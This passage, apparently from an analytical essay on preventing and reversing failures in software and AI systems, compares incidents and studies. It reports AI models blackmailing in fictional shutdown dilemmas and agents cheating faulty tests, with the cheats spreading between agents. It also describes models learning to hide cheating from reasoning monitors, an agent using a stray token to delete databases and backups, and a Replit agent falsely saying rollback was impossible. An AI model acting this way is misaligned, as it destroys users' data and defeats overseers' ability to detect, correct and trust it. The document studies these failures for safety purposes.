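| Elite | 19% | 5% | Less than an hour |
| High | 22% | 20% | Less than a day |
| Medium | 35% | 10% | Less than a day |
| Low | 25% | 40% | A week to a month |

The low tier had eight times the failure rate of the elite tier and took at least 168 times as long to recover. As with the American hospitals, the gap in rescue is much larger than the gap in errors, and part of it comes from sorting teams by the outcomes being compared. The high tier had twice the failure rate of the medium tier, although it released more often and faster.

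RedMonk (2025) explains that failure rates did not move together with DORA's other measures. In 2024 DORA therefore grouped recovery time with speed of delivery and added a measure of instability, the share of releases that are unplanned and made to fix problems. Teams that release quickly also tend to recover quickly, but their speed is a poor guide to how often their changes fail. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) replaced the tiers with descriptive types of team.

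More recent figures come from CircleCI (2026), which sells software that tests code before release. In its February data, 70.8% of runs on customers' main code branch succeeded, the lowest share in over five years. The typical team took 72 minutes to recover from a failure, 13% longer than a year earlier. CircleCI blames AI-generated code. Google Cloud (2025) likewise reports that AI speeds up development and the extra changes cause instability in teams without strong testing and fast feedback.

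CircleCI recommends a success rate of 90% and a recovery time of 60 minutes. A team that makes five changes a day, with a typical success rate and recovery time, loses about 105 minutes a day to failures. Meeting the recovery target would reduce this to 88 minutes, and meeting the success target would reduce it to 36. Such a team should therefore work on preventing failures, unless the success target is far harder to meet. However, most of these failures happen before customers see anything, so they are weak evidence of the harm from failures that do reach customers.

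Average repair times can also be badly misleading. Suppose a service has nine outages of ten minutes and one of ten hours. The mean is 69 minutes, although no outage lasted close to 69 minutes. If engineers prevent all nine short outages, total downtime falls by 13%, but the mean repair time rises to ten hours. A manager who watched only the mean would wrongly conclude that repairs had become much slower.

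Such averages are also noisy. If a service has 20 outages a quarter, and the standard deviation of their lengths is one and a half times the mean, chance alone will typically move the quarterly mean by about a third, so a real improvement of 20% would be hard to tell from chance. Patterson raises similar doubts about mean time to failure, the other average in the formula. A disk rated at a million hours should average more than a century before failing, but its manufacturer expects it to last five years, and the rating assumes that nobody damaged it in shipping or let it overheat.

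If a team measures repair time from when someone opens an incident, a fault that nobody noticed for a month can still count as quickly repaired. Total harm since the fault began is a better measure.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software, which works deep inside the operating system to detect attacks. The update made Falcon try to read data that did not exist, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, it had affected about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft.

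The crashes were obvious, and the company quickly withdrew the file, but this protected only machines that had not yet received it. The others still had the faulty file, so restarting them, the remedy that Candea and colleagues liked best, made them crash again, usually before they could download the correction.

In most cases, someone had to start each computer in a special mode and delete the file, and on encrypted machines they first had to find a recovery key. At fifteen minutes a machine, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours, or roughly a thousand working years. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were back online after six days and about 99% after ten. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its losses at $500 million.

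CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version behind. But it sent this kind of update, which contained only data for recognising new attacks, to everyone at once to respond quickly to new threats. An automatic check should have rejected the file, but the check was also faulty. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of the affected machines first and stopped there, about 85,000 computers would have needed repair. It has since started releasing these updates in stages too.

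If a system sends copies of itself or its instructions elsewhere, reversal has to reach those copies too. An AI company that serves a model from its own data centres can replace it for everyone, but it cannot replace the copies of a model whose weights people have downloaded.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that flattered its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

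The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", although they were mostly worried about tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI released the update because it trusted the positive results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

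The trial with users was a staged release, and it failed because it measured what users liked. People tend to like flattery, so the fault improved the score. A longer trial or a larger group would only have made OpenAI more confident. The same bias had probably entered the training, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that users soon complained about GPT-4o's over-the-top flattery. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had to work out for themselves that the model was different.

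The rescue went well as an engineering operation. OpenAI recognised the problem about two days after completing the release, reduced it within hours and removed it two days later. But people had been using the service throughout. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and it mentions risks to mental health. Restoring the old version could not reverse any decisions users had already made with the model's encouragement, such as quitting a job.

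Nobody has published a count of such cases. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the update led one in 100,000 of them to do something harmful, it affected 5,000 people in this way. OpenAI had no practical way to find them, since a person who receives flattering bad advice may never see it as a fault to report.

Prevention might have taken little extra work here. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but had not turned their work into a release test. It has since promised to add one, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when other measurements look good. It also plans to offer some models first to volunteers who will give feedback, which should help as long as the feedback covers more than whether they enjoyed the conversation.

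### Why faults in Claude lasted for weeks

Three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made their answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes them in unusual detail:

- A routing error sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. It began on 5 August with 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.
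- A wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally made very unlikely words probable. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code had obvious syntax errors.
- New code for choosing the next word exposed an old fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. In some conditions, the system dropped the most probable word from consideration.

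The third fault, in the compiler, had been present for some time, but a workaround Anthropic added in December 2024 for a related problem happened to hide it. In August 2025 engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a similar account of three further problems in its coding agent Claude Code and related products. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short.

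| Problem | Introduced | Withdrawn or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Unlikely words | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler fault | 25 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 10 to 18 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Short answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

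Almost all of this time went on detection and diagnosis. Anthropic could restore an earlier setting quickly once it knew which one to restore. It withdrew the suspect code from Sonnet 4 even though it could not reproduce the compiler fault there. One of the best features of rollback is that an operator with a known good version can return to it without first understanding the fault.

In 2025, Anthropic released the changes to a small canary group first, but its evaluations were too noisy to pick up the damage. This was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which helps users but made the fault harder to see. Anthropic also took longer to detect the fault because it did not run those evaluations continuously on the live service, where requests were going to the wrong servers.

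A small fault is hard to find by grading answers. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are normally bad, and every answer from a wrong server is bad. To have an 80% chance of noticing the difference at the usual statistical threshold, a tester would need to grade about 7,000 answers if 0.8% of requests were misrouted, but only about 25 if 16% were. In practice, many of the misrouted answers were probably fine, so the real numbers would be higher.

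Users' complaints gave earlier warning but were hard to interpret, because the three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms. After a request went to a wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too, so some users were badly affected while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message misrouted. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change.

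Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not sent in as feedback, so the engineers often could not look at the bad answers. The company did not propose to drop these rules. Monitoring every conversation would detect more faults, but it would also create a privacy risk.

Users filled much of the gap. In its public notice about the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked people whose detailed reports had helped it isolate the faults. Relying on such reports works for bad code, which users notice and resent, but would have worked less well for subtly wrong medical advice.

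Some engineers thought Anthropic should have concentrated more on prevention. In comments collected in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Mike Hearn was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether running the same model on three kinds of hardware was worth the trouble. Schmid's point is stronger, because each additional platform multiplies the combinations to check. A unit test might well have missed the compiler fault, which appeared or disappeared depending on what ran before it and even whether debugging tools were switched on.

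The deleted-reasoning bug of 2026 supports this doubt about tests. It got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole system and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated internal experiments hid it from investigators, who needed more than a week to find the cause. When Anthropic later ran its review tool on the faulty code, the tool found the bug with Claude Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. This suggests that prevention may improve as models do, though it is only one bug and the company knew where to look.

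After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on the live service. In March 2026, its evaluations and internal use again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported. These new problems were in the product around the model rather than in the servers, so the earlier improvements may have worked where the company applied them. Anthropic has now promised to have more staff use the public version, test each change to the system prompt on a wider set of evaluations, and release risky changes gradually after a waiting period.

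Anthropic also reset all subscribers' usage limits as compensation. By then, Fortune (2026) reports, some users had cancelled their subscriptions and an executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Neither the reset nor the restored software regained their trust or recovered the working hours they had spent on bad code.

### Agents that revise their own code

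In all of these cases, people decided which version should run. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an automatic process decides instead. In the experiments, a language model repeatedly rewrote a small program that checks whether an action is permitted, with the goal of reducing the computing resources it used. After each round, a selection rule chose which version would handle the next requests.

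In one typical case, the original program asked for permission before every action. A revised version saved the answer and asked again only when the user's access token changed. It made fewer permission checks and passed every test. The researchers then changed the environment so that someone higher up could withdraw a permission without changing the token. The revised program kept acting after permission was withdrawn, while the original still worked correctly.

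The main experiment followed 48 histories, each a long series of revisions by either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 4.5. After the environment changed, an unsafe program stayed in use in 22 of them, all with GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor. In each of these, the archive of earlier versions contained a correct program. The selection rule did not choose it because the rule ranked programs by historical scores, which came from tests run before the change, and the unsafe program still had the best score.

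Zhang and colleagues then took the same histories and retested the stored programs under the new conditions before continuing. The next table compares the two methods after 60 revisions, first on the researchers' own tests and then on combinations of events not used in the selection.

| Out of 48 histories | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, new combinations | Fully correct, new combinations |
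|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical scores | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Refreshed scores | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

Retesting replaced the unsafe program before the editor had written any new code. The three unsafe programs in the last row show that the quality of the tests limits how well this kind of rescue works.

A second selection rule caused a separate problem, which did not contribute to the 22 cases. Under this rule, the current program stays in use if it and all proposed replacements fail their tests. This avoids installing a failed replacement but leaves a failed program running. The researchers gave two editors 42 failed programs each and compared the rule with a fallback to the original program, using the same proposals and test results. In 14 cases, every candidate failed. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while the fallback made all 14 safe.

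In the loss formula's terms, detection was perfect in those 14 cases but reversal was zero, only because of what the rule did when it had no good candidate. An operator can fix that without a better model or test.

The fallback still has to pass the current tests. Some programs that had been safe under the old conditions failed under the new ones, so automatically returning to the last approved version could have installed another unsafe program. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the system choose any stored version that passed them, and pause if none did. In one experiment, a change made every stored program unsafe, so the system paused, which prevented further harm until the editor produced a repair that passed.

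Three weaker editors also did better when they went back to the original program instead of revising the failed one. After six rounds, they had left only one of the 42 failed programs unsafe, compared with 14 when they revised the failed code. An operator can run a safe old version while the editor works on a new one, so a slow repair doesn't have to prolong the danger.

Revision was still beneficial with these safeguards in place. In a longer experiment with four kinds of task, programs chosen with full testing or with fallback to a tested version ended fully correct and cost on average over 43% less to run than the originals. That figure excludes the cost of testing, which could exceed the savings for a program that runs only briefly.

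The experiments were small and controlled. The researchers began with a correct program, wrote down exactly what was permitted and had reliable tests for it. A company whose agent revises its own prompts and tools may have none of these. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes testing each update on tasks that weren't used to develop it, then releasing it to a canary group. He would compare the agent's important abilities with those of a fixed earlier version, not just the latest one. If each of 20 updates makes an agent 1% worse, comparisons with the latest version may never raise an alarm, even though the total loss is 18%. Lonkar has worked out the statistics but has not tried the method on a real agent.

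No rule for choosing the next version can reverse what the previous version did. Some of Zhang and colleagues' agents ended with a correct program but had acted without permission along the way. In the real world, those actions might have been payments or file deletions, which someone would have to undo one by one.

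## Training AI models not to misbehave

If a model never takes an unauthorised action, no one has to reverse one. Prevention is also easier to spread, because better training reaches every copy of a model, while each firm that runs agents has to build its own alarms and backups. In 2026 Anthropic published unusually good evidence that such training can work.

### Teaching reasons as well as right answers

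The evidence comes from a test in which a model faces a fictional dilemma. In one version, the model reads company emails showing that an employee is about to wipe the model and that he is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed him.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would stop this. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models had finished their initial training on a large body of text before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so neither could have read about the test in that text. The next table shows how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of further training, averaged over three dilemmas about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

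| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | about 29 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasons | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The data in the second row were about 10,000 examples in which a model faced a dilemma much like those in the test and behaved well. Training on them helped only a little. For the next two rows, the researchers told the model that wrote the examples to think about openness, rules and human authority, then removed those instructions before training. The actions were still right, but the answers now gave reasons for them.

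In the last dataset, the user has the dilemma and asks for advice about a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The model gives a careful answer without using tools, whereas in the test it acts on its own. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and when the researchers skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

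Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic saw the same thing in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model it had trained on such dilemmas. The model almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

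Prevention depends on this kind of carry-over more than rescue does. The shop's alarm goes off when orders vanish, whatever led the agent to delete them, but training helps only if its effect carries over to the situation where the agent would have misbehaved. Suppose training removes 95% of misbehaviour in familiar situations and none in unfamiliar ones. If half of the agent's misbehaviour happened in unfamiliar situations before training, the true error rate falls by less than half, although the developer's test, which covers only familiar situations, shows a 95% fall.

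Training on text without any such dilemmas also reduced misbehavior. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% after training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AIs. In support of this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one dilemma when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

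The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That was a fairly easy test, because the researchers used only tasks meant to make the model less harmful. They say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from another Anthropic team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and found a few that generalised well, while Lindsey describes what usually happens. Lindsey also mentions newer problems that the three dilemmas did not cover, such as cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions.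 Training can evidently remove most of a known problem, but it is much less certain how much it reduces unknown ones.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's situation can change just because it starts working with others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at specific tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone.

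Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Differences between the problems could explain some of that gap, since a team is more likely to contain a cheat if its problem is easy to cheat on. But when Vaid planted an accepted cheat in the file, 96% of the agents that saw it cheated.

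The first cheats came largely from one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When the instructions included it, 44% of agents working alone cheated. Without it, 6% of agents that worked in a team and had an empty file cheated. Anyone who runs such a team can remove the sentence without any downside.

Rejecting the cheats did not stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the code in the file still cheated. It isn't clear how much of this came from seeing the cheat, because the cheating rate with an empty file ranged from 6% to 44% depending on the instructions. In another experiment, copying fell only from 96% to 68% when agents were told that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

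The loss formula counts each failure separately, so it leaves out this kind of spread. Suppose three teammates read each rejected cheat, and reading it raises each one's chance of cheating from 7% to 34%. Each cheat then leads to 3 × 0.27, or 0.81, further cheats on average. By the same sum as for chains of surgical complications, one original cheat becomes 1/(1 − 0.81), or about five. The reviewer will therefore face, and miss, about five times as many cheats. With six readers, each cheat would lead to more than one other, and cheating would keep spreading until there were no new agents left to reach.

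A rescue system for a team of agents therefore has to keep other agents from copying a cheat, as well as reject the work. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting a rejected cheat from the file would stop the spread. Early warnings already look promising. When the file showed one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, two did. Once the system had accepted the cheat, however, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

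Handing the work to a new agent also reduced cheating. On a new problem with an empty file, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the old one's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the old agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if it had not.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no code carried a label. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the second problem nobody cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

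The best defence in these experiments was to use a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. This result supports prevention, but that support may be fragile. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

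### Small error rates over many steps

Models also make plain mistakes, including on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

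An agent's job may take dozens of steps. If it gets each step right 97% of the time, and errors on different steps are independent, the probability that it completes n steps without an error is 0.97ⁿ. The last column of the table shows the result with a check that catches and corrects nine in ten errors before the next step.

| Steps | No errors, without a check | No uncorrected errors, with the check |
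|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 97% |
| 50 | 22% | 86% |
| 100 | 5% | 74% |

An agent with no check on its work would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right to have a 90% chance of finishing 100 steps without an error.

The share of jobs that go wrong depends heavily on whether errors are independent. Suppose instead that the model always fails on 3% of the kinds of step it might face and never on the others, and that each job repeats one kind of step 100 times. Then 97% of jobs have no errors and the other 3% fail at every step. Real work probably falls between this case and full independence, and an early error can also make later ones more likely.

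The 97% is also a poor estimate for most office agents. Kelly and colleagues chose easy questions that models find hard, starting from those that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. Misread images caused about 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Agents that work with text should do better, as the 1.9% rate of harmful actions on whole WorkBench tasks suggests.

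The exam results also offer some support for rescue, because the same five models scored 100% on a measure that requires only one success in four attempts. They could produce the right answer, so a check that always recognised it would remove the remaining errors. Good tests may provide such a check for code. For a picture of coffee mugs, the obvious checker is another model, which may misread the picture too.

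### When prevention and detection fail together

Training and monitoring protect much less in combination if they share weaknesses, as several copies of one model do. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) give the two extremes for ten layers of defence that each fail 10% of the time. If the layers fail independently, all ten fail together in one case in ten billion, but if they always fail in the same cases, the risk stays at 10%.

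Most real layers fall between these extremes. For two layers that fail with probabilities a and b, and whose failures have a correlation of c:

**probability that both fail = a × b + c × √(a × (1 − a) × b × (1 − b))**

| Correlation (c) | Each layer fails 10% of the time | Each layer fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

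A correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice in practice, nearly doubles the joint risk for the weaker layers and makes it eleven times as high for the stronger ones. The more reliable the layers are, the more a developer overestimates their combined protection by assuming they fail independently.

Dung and Mai then ask which alignment methods would fail under the same conditions. They consider seven conditions:

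- Developers are unwilling to pay for safety, in money or in performance.
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AIs collude with one another.
- Narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Checking work is not much easier than doing it.
- Alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

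| Method | How it works | Conditions it should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training rewards the better ones | Unwillingness to pay, collusion |
| AI feedback | An AI rates answers by written principles | Unwillingness to pay |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Unwillingness to pay |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | Early pretence |
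| Representation engineering | Engineers find and change concepts inside the model | All except early pretence and dangerous carry-over |
| Scientist AI | An AI explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Early pretence, broad misbehaviour, hard checking, dangerous carry-over |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the result | Jumps in ability, broad misbehaviour, hard checking |

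The three cheapest methods, at the top, share five weaknesses, so combining them adds less protection than it seems to. Debate and representation engineering cover each other's weaknesses much better, leaving only dangerous carry-over. Every method except Scientist AI has that weakness, which resembles the problem Lindsey describes.

These are judgements rather than measurements, and some are shaky. For iterated amplification, the paper's table and text are inconsistent about early pretence and collusion, so the table above omits both. The analysis also treats each condition as either present or absent, so it can't provide a value for c.

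Dung and Mai leave out monitoring, but they expect it to be a useful extra layer because it works so differently from training. If monitoring does fail in different cases than training, that is a reason to spend additional money on rescue rather than on a fourth way of rewarding good answers.

Training can destroy that difference. Suppose an agent would cause 100 failures and its monitor can recognise 80 of them. The developer trains the agent on what the monitor catches, which removes 76 of the 80 and none of the other 20. The error rate falls by 76%, but the detection rate falls from 80% to 17%, because the monitor recognises only four of the 24 remaining failures. The number of undetected failures is still 20. Kutasov and colleagues call training on dilemmas like those in the test risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

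The result can be worse if the model learns to hide its misbehavior. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor that could detect cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained the model extensively, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning.

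Monitors that read a model's reasoning may be getting less effective even without such training. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, an agent's error rate on ordinary tasks and its monitor's detection rate can both fall as models become more capable. Lindsey's team is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning.

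Using a different company's model as the monitor does not guarantee independent errors either. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, examined tasks that five or more models had failed. On the median task, 80% of the failures had the same cause. Choosing tasks that many models fail makes shared causes more likely, so the overlap on ordinary errors may be smaller. Still, a firm that tests its monitor on artificial errors could badly underestimate how many real errors it misses. If the monitor catches 90% of the artificial errors but only 60% of the agent's own, it misses four times the share that the firm expects.

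The firm can measure detection on a sample of the agent's real work that people have checked independently. Developers can also keep some tests out of training so that a good score on them is still informative. Kutasov and colleagues trained on advice and stories and kept the fictional dilemmas for testing.

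## AI agents that damage files and databases

When neither training nor monitoring stops a mistake, someone has to restore whatever the agent changed. Their success depends on which copies exist, who can restore them, and what other people have done in the meantime. Someone also has to attempt the restore, and in a well-known case from July 2025, the user nearly gave up on one that worked.

### The Replit deletion

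Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, had spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes code from users' descriptions. He had declared a code freeze and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr, some of the agent's database queries returned nothing, and it then ran commands that deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

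Fortune (2025) reports that the agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin questioned it. It also told him that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. That was false. Lemkin wrote in posts from 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, that "the rollback did work".

The accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it "manually", while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. These accounts could both be true if Lemkin used a restore feature that Replit had built. According to TechSpot's *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database*, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that backups and a one-click restore existed. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes. According to the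 guide, a rollback also discards everything done since the checkpoint, including the user's own edits, so Lemkin may have lost some work.

In terms of the loss formula, Lemkin noticed the failure in time and had a way to reverse it, but the agent's false statement almost stopped him from using it. Suppose a platform's restore works 95% of the time. If the agent wrongly tells 40% of users that it cannot work, and half of those users give up, the reversal rate falls to 76%, even though the backups have not changed.

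SaaStr attributes the false statement partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation. Within 72 hours, Replit announced changes. It improved rescue by giving agents that documentation and making restoring easier. It also promised a mode in which the agent can only plan, and it separated development databases from live ones. An agent with no access to the live database cannot delete it, however badly it follows instructions. SaaStr thinks the separation would have prevented the deletion, but that Replit still can't enforce a code freeze.

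Other agents also report their damage poorly. In Kaya and colleagues' database trials with small models, the agent left no usable account in at least 20% of the trials where it caused damage, mostly because it ran out of turns first. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write missed or denied the change.

Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a failed repair by Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. A user asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each move then destroyed a file. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that people or separate systems may have to handle recovery, because the mistaken assumption that caused the damage also undermines the agent's attempt to repair it.

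### Backups that the agent can delete too

Kaya and colleagues discuss the Replit case alongside two from 2026. In February, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club ran a command that removes cloud infrastructure, using an outdated list of what belonged to the project. The command deleted the live database and its automatic snapshots. The data was recovered a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally. In April, an agent at PocketOS ran into a problem with its credentials during a test task and found a more powerful access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held both the live database and its backups. The hosting company restored the data from its own copies.

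In all three cases, the data was recovered from a copy that the agent could not reach. The customers' own backups did not help in the two later cases, because the agent could delete them together with the data. A single mistake can defeat two copies under one set of credentials, just as it can defeat two monitors built on the same model. The owners were also lucky that their providers held extra copies, which no customer should count on.

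An agent may delete a backup because it looks like clutter. Kaya and colleagues recorded permanent loss in 392 trials with the databases' default settings, and in 215 of those the agent lost only a backup copy of the orders table. One task was to tidy up the database and remove everything not on a list, and the list did not include the copy. Agents also deleted it when asked to free disk space.

A basic backup kept elsewhere works well by comparison. Kaya and colleagues used a script, rather than a model, to apply 22 typical mistakes to four databases, then followed each database's standard backup and recovery instructions. This restored the protected rows every time. The recovery was incomplete on MySQL and MariaDB, where an administrator account created by one of the mistakes remained after the restore.

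### Letting the agent act and checking afterwards

If undo is reliable enough, an operator could let agents act freely and inspect only the results. *GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed this before agents were in wide use. Judging the result is often easier than approving a command in advance, which requires working out from the code what it will do and is hard even for programmers. The paper compares judging the result to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but accepts that checking the process may be better for something like an audit report.

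Their system relies on two safeguards, undo and damage confinement. It offers two kinds of undo:

- **Reversal.** The model writes an opposite command for each action. Other people can go on using the database in the meantime, but the opposite command may be wrong. The system can try it out first on a miniature database, but the model writes that database too, so the same misunderstanding could affect both.
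- **Versioning.** The database treats the change as provisional until the user accepts it, and otherwise returns to the earlier state. For files, the system uses Git, a program that stores successive versions. This gives a real guarantee but costs more computing, and other users may have to wait until someone has accepted or rejected the change.

If an engineer takes ten minutes to inspect a change to the orders table, customers may be unable to place orders during that time, which could rule out versioning for a busy shop.

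Confinement is for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. A user might let the agent read mail but not send it. The system also gives the agent only the credentials that a request seems to need, which it decides by looking for the service's name in the request. Confinement can fail when a powerful token is left in a file, as PocketOS shows. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a database table and restricted the agents' own permissions. Agents used the password in only 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly because they seldom came across it. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it.

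Patil and colleagues describe a design but do not measure how often its undo works. A rough calculation shows when checking afterwards would be worthwhile. Suppose that reading a command in advance takes a person five minutes and catches 60% of errors, while looking at the result takes one minute and catches 90%, and the undo then succeeds 95% of the time. Suppose also that a fifth of actions and a fifth of errors are irreversible, and that an irreversible error does ten units of harm and a reversible one does one.

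| When a person checks | Minutes per action | Harm left per 100 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 5 | 112 |
| After every action | 1 | 212 |
| Before irreversible actions, after all others | 1.8 | 92 |

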